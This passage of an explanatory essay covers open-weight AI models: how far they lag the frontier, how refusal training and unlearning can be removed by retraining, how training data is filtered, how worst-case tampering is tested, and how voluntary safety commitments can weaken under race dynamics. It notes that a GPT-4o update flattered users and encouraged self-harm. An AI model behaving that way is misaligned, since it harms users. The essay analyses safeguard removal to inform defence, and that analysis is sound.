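Other estimates fall in or near the same range. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a single researcher's page, uses a different general index. Another estimate comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, and is reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two newer results, for hacking and for reasoning about photographs of half-assembled furniture.

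| Source | Date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Watch | Tested April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open models, general index | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | GLM-5.2, another general index | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Open models, furniture photographs | About 7 months |
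| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These estimates do not show the gap between open and closed models narrowing steadily. The AI Security Institute saw the gap in hacking shrink between 2025 and mid-2026, but Epoch's estimate of the general gap rose to four months, from the three it reported in October 2025. Averages also hide how much the gap varies from one advance to the next. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which tracks scores on a test called WeirdML, reports that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. Yet the first really capable open model that reasons step by step appeared only four months after OpenAI's first model of that kind.

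How capable Kimi K3 appears depends heavily on the test. After it did well in Arena's coding tests, British and American government testers assessed its hacking. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 beat GLM-5.2 but fell far short of the best American models. On 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, K3 never made the target run the attacker's own code, the most serious result. The best American models, with their safeguards switched off for the test, did so on an average of 20. On the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten.

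Developers' own figures can make their models look better than broader measures do. Z.ai reported at GLM-5.3's launch in August that the model scored higher than the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models at finding known security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). On Epoch's broader hacking index, GLM-5.3 trails the leading models by half a year or more.

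Capable systems take longer to reach home computers. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. K3 is too large for such a card, but if that pattern continues, a much smaller model should be able to do about as much by the summer of 2027.

### If the lag or the running cost changed

Very few organisations can build a frontier model, but a great many people can obtain something close to what the frontier was four to eight months ago. The sceptic's premise that unguarded systems will be capable enough to do harm requires this lag to be short and running costs to be low, but it doesn't require anyone to build at the frontier. Either condition could change.

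If the lag between closed and open models shrank to a few weeks, someone refused by a closed model could switch to an open one and lose almost no capability. Safeguards on closed models would then stop only people who did not look for an alternative. If the lag grew to two years, an attacker using an open model would be at a large disadvantage against defenders using a current one. Harms that require only a fixed level of capability would still become possible, but later.

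The lag depends partly on decisions by a few companies. Most of the strongest downloadable models come from four Chinese developers (Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba), and people can download only what such companies choose to publish. Axios reports that Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. The lag would probably grow quickly if all four stopped publishing their best models, and it might also grow quickly if they lost access to advanced chips or to other models' answers. The sceptic can fairly reply that one remaining publisher would be enough to keep the lag short, and that nobody can take back the models already released.

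The cost of running a model affects how many people can use it after its release. If the best open models keep getting larger, private copies will stay mostly with companies, governments and well-funded criminals, and everyone else will have to use a hosting or rental company that could turn them away. That obstacle is temporary if the same abilities keep moving to home computers within a year.

The cost is already low enough for some crimes. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could use Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks that needed one click from the victim. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Epoch estimated that the model was more than half a year behind the frontier at hacking.

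## Safeguards in models that anyone can download

Safeguards that are part of a developer's service do not apply to private copies of a model. Safeguards built into the weights come with the download, but anyone who has the weights can try to remove those safeguards through further training.

| Safeguard | Closed model | Private copy of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | The developer runs them on every request | The user can switch them off or never install them |
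| Monitoring and account bans | The developer sees the requests and can close the account | There is no account, and the developer sees nothing |
| Updates | The developer changes the model for everyone at once | Each user decides whether to install the new version |
| Recall | The developer can withdraw the model | Existing copies keep working |
| Refusal training | Present, though jailbreaks can get around it | Present at first, but the user can remove it |
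| Missing knowledge | Absent unless someone supplies it | Absent until the user supplies it or retrains the model |

Updates and recalls matter because developers sometimes discover a fault only after release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. If someone found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but could not make anyone switch to it.

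Some developers, including Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia, publish separate filter models alongside their main models. These help a business that wants a safe product, but a user who wants to do harm can leave them out. Licences are also hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited. The paper adds that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for an ordinary task, and that standard tests often miss the change.

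### Refusals and the knowledge underneath

People can remove refusal training from an open-weight model quickly and cheaply. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face labeled as altered in this way, though many are probably versions of the same few originals. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

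Refusal training is fragile because it comes after a language model has acquired most of its knowledge. The model acquires that knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Refusal training mostly changes how the model responds to a request and leaves the knowledge in place, so someone who removes the refusals does not have to teach the model anything new.

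Developers can also try to delete the knowledge itself after pretraining, a process called unlearning. Inventors of unlearning methods often report that their methods withstand retraining on thousands of examples or more. But according to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack the same methods, even the best usually fail within several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment to the model's weights. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

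### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A sturdier approach is to make sure the model never learns the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology, using a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their target was a body of facts about viruses, genetics and laboratory techniques that are relevant to biological weapons but safe to study. They filtered the training data in three steps:

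1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on these subjects.
2. Software searched every training document for the terms. Nearly 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training data.
3. A small program that had learned from labelled examples read the remaining documents and discarded those it judged too close to the target.

The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. In a stricter version, the team skipped the last step and discarded every document containing two or more of the terms, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The team then trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, including one on unfiltered data for comparison.

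The standard multiple-choice test for this kind of knowledge can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while guessing at random would score 25%. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also used a version of the test in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

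The researchers then attacked the filtered models by retraining them on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subjects, in up to 10,000 steps. The models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with safeguards added after pretraining. The researchers also fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text, but it did not restore the knowledge that filtering had kept out. A filtered model should therefore be much less likely to become dangerous by accident.

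A determined attacker could retrain the models further. The retraining text was less than a thousandth of the text the models had already been trained on, and the whole attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred training steps can almost certainly run thousands. They suspect that finding good training material is harder. An earlier research project had spent over $200,000 on the documents and tests that O'Brien and colleagues used, and genuinely dangerous documents should be harder to put together. But nobody has measured how much of this material an attacker would need, so the size of this obstacle is unknown.

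More recent work suggests that developers can make safeguards even harder to undo. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and also, at intervals during pretraining, trained the model to get worse at predicting such text. To make the model predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much of that text as with filtering alone. The largest reported gain comes from a model with one billion weights, which is tiny by current standards.

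How model size affects filtering matters because the dangerous models will be large. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites an encouraging result from Rathi and Radford, who found that filtering reduced unwanted abilities more in larger models, though they tested none above 1.8 billion weights. The paper also notes that developers of biological models, which work with genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, adopted filtering before anyone had tested its durability in such models. For example, the developers of Evo 2 left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data.

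### When someone supplies the missing text

A model that was never trained on a subject can still answer questions about it when given relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstracts. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the supplied text, but none of the defences worked when the attacker both supplied the text and retrained the model.

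How much a search engine makes a filtered model more useful to an attacker depends on what the model adds to the text it finds. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage with a search engine can read it without a model's help. But finding the right passage takes skill. Human experts are better than novices at searching for answers in their own field, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models, though they know of no direct test on large ones. If they are right, a filtered model with a search engine would still help an attacker less than an unfiltered one.

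Filtering has done less to change how models tend to behave. When other researchers removed toxic and other harmful text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak after safety training than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because a precise scientific fact appears in only a few documents, while a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or obliging. If so, filtering would be a better defence against misuse than against loss of control, which depends heavily on a system's tendencies.

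### Testing the worst case before release

Developers cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, so they have to look for dangers first. One way is to test the most dangerous version of the model they can make. Checking that the original model refuses harmful requests is not enough, because an attacker will remove the refusals.

OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b in 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wanted to know whether attackers could fine-tune the model until it reached the company's "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. A model reaches the High level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

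Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not train such a model from scratch. They made a version that almost never refused, then used OpenAI's best methods to train it further for biology and for hacking. They compared the results with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below the High level, and with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

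The biology training improved the model's results considerably, partly because the model had stopped refusing. In OpenAI's tests, the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the others. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with web browsing.

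The hacking training made little difference. The model still performed worse than o3, and neither could complete an attack on OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches, and more training on hacking did not fix these problems.

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level in either area. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might slightly increase the biological abilities available in open-weight models but would not advance them significantly, and OpenAI published the weights.

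This is better evidence than a refusal test, but it has several weaknesses. The researchers had fairly little specialised training data and used simple tools, so a real attacker might get more out of the model. They also did not give the Chinese models the same hostile training, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models already were. That error makes gpt-oss seem to add more risk than it did, so it does not undermine the decision to release it. A harder problem is that a test before release can only use the methods available at the time, while an attacker in 2027 can apply newer training methods and tools to the same weights.

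Comparing each release only with existing models can also mislead, because small increases in risk add up over time. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged this and expected that even small open-weight models might reach the High level if progress continued.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI made the decision under its own rules and without outside oversight. They write that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests. Casper and colleagues looked at the ten most-downloaded families of open-weight language models released in 2025 and found reports of deliberate tampering tests only for gpt-oss. Other developers may have run such tests without publishing them.

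### What researchers have not solved

Wallace and colleagues also found a result that seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the data from several biology datasets. Halving the data evidently had little effect, because the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability for which the company had not made the same cut.

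One possible explanation is that O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all material on a subject, while OpenAI left half of those biology datasets in place, which may be enough for a large model to learn from. Casper and colleagues conclude that the results of filtering depend on how developers do it. They can't say much more, because developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how they chose it.

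One paper lists 16 unsolved technical problems with open-weight models, several of which concern filtering training data. A filter has to recognise dangerous material in every language the data contains. Larger models may need stricter filters if they can learn from fewer examples. A model might also work out something dangerous from documents that are individually harmless, and no theory yet predicts when this will happen.

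These safeguards are hard to test because an attacker can alter a model in many ways besides fine-tuning, and a safeguard that withstands one may fail against another. Testing every combination of alterations would be impractical, and researchers have not agreed on a standard set to test. A developer who reports that a model "resists tampering" may have tested only the attacks the model was built to resist.

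Casper and colleagues also discuss ways to avoid publishing the whole model at once. A developer could keep part of the model on its own servers and let users run the rest, which would preserve some control while the developer watched for misuse. But the constant traffic between the two parts slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. The developer could also publish the model in encrypted form, so that it works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Existing methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, far too few for a frontier model.

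Public models are also difficult to trace. Developers can hide an identifying mark in the weights, but ordinary changes, such as compressing the model or merging it with another, can erase it. Software can sometimes infer which model another was derived from. Doing this for every model on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and the results would be least reliable for models whose origin someone had deliberately disguised.

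### What filtering costs

The strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* discarded about one document in twelve, and many of those were harmless. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability outside biology, but they acknowledge that standard tests may miss other effects. A model that knows little about viruses is also less useful to a vaccine researcher. The developer of a closed model could give trusted customers access to a separate library of the missing material. With an open-weight model, anyone who has the material can give it to the model, and the developer cannot check who they are.

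More precise filters would reduce the loss. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so discarding whole documents also removes good data. Filtering individual tokens is meant to avoid this. But a developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to train the model again from scratch.

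Filtering is harder to apply to cybersecurity than to biology. Most people who use a language model never need to know how a virus becomes more infectious, but programmers constantly need to know how software fails. Finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to break in, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate the two. OpenAI's hacking tests suggest another difficulty, because the model's main shortcomings were in general skills such as managing time and using tools. Developers are working hard to improve those skills for ordinary customers, and filtering out hacking manuals would not prevent that improvement.

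A developer that filters its training data accepts these drawbacks, while its competitors can publish unfiltered models. An attacker who finds that one open-weight model lacks knowledge of virology can download another, so filtering does little to reduce misuse unless the other capable models have the same gap.

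## Why voluntary standards do not bind every developer

A developer that filters its training data, or holds back a release for a month of safety tests, spends its own time and money, while most of the benefit goes to people who never buy its products. A competitor that skips these precautions saves that time and money. Companies that follow voluntary standards accept this disadvantage, and no authority can punish a company that refuses to follow them or quietly stops.

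### A race that rewards cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe this pressure with a small mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Only one team wins, and only the winner's precautions decide whether the result is a disaster. The model has these quantities:

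- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, or skill at building AI. Each team's *c* is a random number between 0 and *µ*, so a large *µ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 to 1, or how much a team would mind a rival's success.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

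Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, since researchers knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. If every team chooses the same *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

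*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*)

If this comes to 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*).

With two teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of *s* = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. No team in the model is malicious or careless, but the race leaves them all worse off. If there were two teams and both took full precautions, each could expect a payoff of 0.5, compared with 0.25 in the race.

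Knowing more makes things worse. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team looks at its lead over the runner-up, *Δ*, and chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. A narrow lead therefore means few precautions. With *µ* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
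|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less hostility between teams lowers the risk in every case, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams. Adding teams usually raises the risk. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. More teams can then be safer, because the winner among many teams is rarely a weak one taking desperate risks.

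Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements between teams only briefly, but their assumptions can be used to calculate the effect of a single believable promise. Suppose one of the two hostile teams with a 50% chance of disaster promises full precautions, and the other believes it. The other team can now win more easily, so it has less need to skip precautions. Its best choice is a safety level of about 0.82, and the chance of disaster falls to about 12%. The team that made the promise also benefits, because its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33.

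But that team would do even better by secretly cutting its safety to about 0.7, which would break its promise and raise its expected payoff to about 0.43. A rival that can work this out has no reason to believe the promise unless someone can check that the team is keeping it.

The model's percentages are not forecasts. It has one race and one disaster, whereas real developers release one AI system after another and can learn from accidents. Customers may also pay more for a reliable product, so safety does not always put a company at a commercial disadvantage. The model assumes that every team knows exactly how much risk it is running, but a real developer that thinks the danger is imaginary would cut precautions even without a rival. The model does explain why replacing reckless executives with careful ones might not help much if the race stayed the same.

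### Promises to the White House

In 2023, the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased weights and report publicly on what the models could do. Seven companies signed in July, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored companies on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the commitments, using material each company had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point on a question if its own documents showed that it had done what the question described. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, took the top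 six places.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. They were scored on whether they described their cybersecurity for weights, had a programme for detecting disloyal employees, and limited which staff could access the weights. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

These scores measure only the conduct that companies disclosed. A company may have excellent security but keep it secret, perhaps for fear of helping thieves. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish information, so a company could keep the other seven and still score badly. Wang and colleagues also note that the commitment on weights suits some of the companies poorly because they largely do not develop models. The 17% is therefore weak evidence that companies left their weights unprotected, but good evidence that the public couldn't tell whether they had.

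The wording also left the companies a lot of freedom. The July version covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than each company's own best. Several promises were vague, such as the one to empower safety teams. The government created no system for monitoring compliance. Even a perfect score would not have shown that signing changed a company's behaviour, since the company might have done the same things anyway.

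Wang and colleagues propose that, six months after making such commitments, companies publish a report on what they did about each one. In the race model, this kind of checking would let a rival believe a promise.

Nobody cancelled the voluntary commitments, so they outlasted Biden's executive order on AI, which placed binding duties on some developers until his successor rescinded it.

### Chemical plants and programmers

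The chemical industry has been making such promises for much longer than AI companies, which started only a few years ago. In 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical manufacturers' association later adopted Responsible Care, a programme that required its members to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and other matters. For many years, members assessed their own progress without outside certification.

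*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used the US government's register of toxic releases to compare members of the chemical industry's self-regulation programme with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Dirtier companies were more likely to be members, but after the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that industry self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

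Dirty companies may find it harder to improve, so comparing members with non-members needs care. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and adjusted statistically for the kind of company that joins. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference amounts to several years of progress. This may be because the programme's good reputation protected members from pressure to clean up.

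The programme's record on accidents was much better. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same two economists estimated that membership reduced accidents by roughly 70%. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If that explains the difference, voluntary standards for AI should work best against failures that hurt the developer, such as a model that insults customers, and worst against harm to people who have no dealings with the company.

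The association began to require certification by outside auditors in the mid-2000s, after the years these studies covered. Better evidence on outside checks comes from ISO 14001, a voluntary international standard for environmental management under which outside auditors normally certify companies. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, examined more than 3,000 American facilities and found that certified ones reduced their air pollution more than uncertified ones, even after allowing for their past records. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the auditors, since ISO 14001 differs from the association's programme in other ways. But it suggests that a voluntary standard can do some good and that adding inspection is sensible.

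Professional codes of ethics may not restrain individual programmers where their companies' promises fail. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) describes a test of the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for people who work in computing. The researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short descriptions of ethical problems at work and asked what they would do. They told some participants to consider the code and gave the others no such instruction, and they observed no difference in the decisions of the two groups.

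Participants answered questions about imaginary cases after seeing the code briefly, and a study of this size could miss a small effect. The study also provides little evidence about professions that can expel their members. But most programmers don't belong to such a profession, and the result gives no reason to expect that publishing a code will change what they build.

### Frontier safety policies spread and weaken

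METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed in 2023 that AI companies write safety policies. One company piloted such a policy that September, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve. The list included companies in the United States, South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, but none in China. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced similar company commitments, encouraging companies to identify red lines and plan what to do if a model crossed them. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described such commitments as flexible and useful for building consensus, but not a replacement for regulation.

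There are many of these policies, but their contents are less impressive. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored them on four parts of risk management, and the median score on each part was between 16% and 21%. Some developers had also weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. Unless a company publishes its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is fixing an unworkable rule or backing away from a commitment.

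In February 2026, Anthropic made the best-known retreat from a voluntary commitment. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its rewritten policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is close to the rule for the strongest team in the race model, where only a team with a big lead can take precautions without falling behind. The change may have been reasonable from Anthropic's point of view, since a pause by a careful company may achieve little if a less careful one takes its place. But it also means the commitment to pause no longer applies when competition is fiercest.

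In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. They agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The auditor is an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which had no outside check. But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

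Two months later, Anthropic voluntarily postponed early training of its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delays costly and said no incident had prompted them. The company also promised to wait 14 days before using a newly trained AI for research on future models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, and that Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

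A crude reading of the race model would not predict Anthropic's delay. The company accepted a real disadvantage less than two weeks after first selling shares to the public, when investors would presumably have preferred a faster schedule. It may have had enough of a lead to delay without falling behind. It may also hope that rivals will follow, or that a reputation for care will win customers. Whatever the reason, competition had not removed all of Anthropic's freedom to slow down, but the company made this decision itself and can reverse it.

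### Chinese developers change their release rules

Changes at Chinese companies matter more to the dispute over downloadable models, because four of them (Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba) publish most of the strongest ones. Until recently, these companies disclosed little about safety. In October 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety test results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers, according to the Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. Transformer complained in *The problem with DeepSeek* that DeepSeek did not appear to have tested the safety of its V3.2 model before releasing it in late 2025. As with the White House commitments, a lack of disclosure doesn't prove that a company did nothing. Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*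 relays a report from unnamed sources that DeepSeek had assessed the dangers of its models and kept the results private.

In November 2026, Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson described changes at several companies. Alibaba launched the latest version of its flagship model, Qwen, without publishing the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3's weights in August.

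These measures differ in how much they can achieve. Alibaba keeps control of a model by withholding its weights, unless someone steals them. If a developer reduces a model's hacking ability, users who can retrain the model may restore it, and nobody outside Tencent or Moonshot appears to have tested how easily they could. The founder of a Chinese AI safety company told Ding and Anderson that leaving offensive material out of training was a good compromise but could not remove the risk.

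DeepSeek went further on paper when, on 3 December, it published a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic risks", which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The policy sorts each unreleased model into one of three levels by comparing it with other companies' models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek does this separately for each kind of risk. A model with mediocre general scores could therefore be at the highest level for cyberattacks.

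| Level | How the model compares in that risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | An ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least as strong as the best open-weight model, but below the frontier | An analysis of the company's red lines, strict protective measures and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | At the frontier or beyond it | A documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and the committee's approval |

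According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, at L2 DeepSeek must prefer protective measures that still work after release and consider releasing the model in stages. The company must also record how likely and how severe each harm is, how uncertain it is about both, how much the release adds to existing risk, and how much risk builds up over successive releases.

Under the policy, DeepSeek can also approve a model for its website or paid service without approving the weights for download, as Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains. For every model it plans to publish, DeepSeek must run tests with its service's filters switched off, since people who download the model would not have them.

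DeepSeek has not closed any model under the policy and says it remains committed to open weights. Its ethics committee must have at least seven members, from departments including management, security, product and legal. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) notes that the committee may invite outside experts when necessary, but the policy leaves the decision with the company. The policy's red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and a still-developing international discussion, so an outsider would struggle to show that DeepSeek had crossed one. 程 thinks the policy's real test will be how the company measures the safety margin and whether it keeps testing models without their filters.

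A developer that ignores safety could also loosen the rules at one that follows them. DeepSeek's L1 covers any model weaker than the strongest open-weight model, whoever made it. If a careless competitor publishes a model that is much better at hacking, the limit for L1 goes up, and DeepSeek can publish a more dangerous model than before with only an ordinary assessment. The red lines might stop this at the higher levels, if DeepSeek keeps them fixed.

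### Conviction, reputation, imitation or expected law

How long these changes last depends partly on why the companies made them. Their executives may have become worried. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that the hacking ability of models, and soon their biological ability, would reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm". There was good reason to worry, because the security company CrowdStrike had reported in October that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

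The same report gave DeepSeek a reason to think about its reputation, since a company that sells to hospitals and banks does not want to be known as the hackers' favourite supplier. Reputation could also explain why DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, to assess one of its models, and why the assessment was published a week before the new policy. But reputation only influences companies that have something to lose, and companies can gain a good one, as Responsible Care's members did, by looking careful as well as by being careful.

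The Chinese companies show clear signs of imitating American ones. American companies had been restricting access to their best hacking models for months before the Chinese companies acted. DeepSeek's four risk areas are nearly the same as those in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, and its tests without filters are a less demanding version of the worst-case tests that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss-120b in 2025. However, a company can easily copy the headings of a policy without committing to any real safeguards.

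The timing best fits the explanation that the companies expected new laws. China's Ministry of Commerce proposed in October to ban exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, and an official planning agency promised faster work on safety standards in early November. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot acted in the following weeks. The government had long had the power to step in, as Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* pointed out in August, and its failure to stop earlier releases suggested that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. A company that expected officials to change their minds would have good reason to act before the rules were written. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes signs that Beijing wanted different rules for different models, and DeepSeek's three levels would fit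 such a system.

Expected law doesn't fully explain these companies' decisions. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for security reviews before the ministry published its proposal, and DeepSeek's policy covers manipulation and loss of control, which the proposed export ban does not mention. Alibaba may also have had a commercial motive, since customers who can't download the best version of Qwen have to pay Alibaba for access. It still publishes the weights of smaller models.

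A company can have more than one of these motives, and the companies have not said enough for outsiders to tell why they acted. If Beijing dropped its proposal, we would expect companies that were only preparing for the law to relax their restrictions and those that had acted from conviction to keep them. Until then, it would be a mistake to count these changes as a success for purely voluntary standards, because some companies may have expected the restrictions to become mandatory.

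### Prototypes for rules

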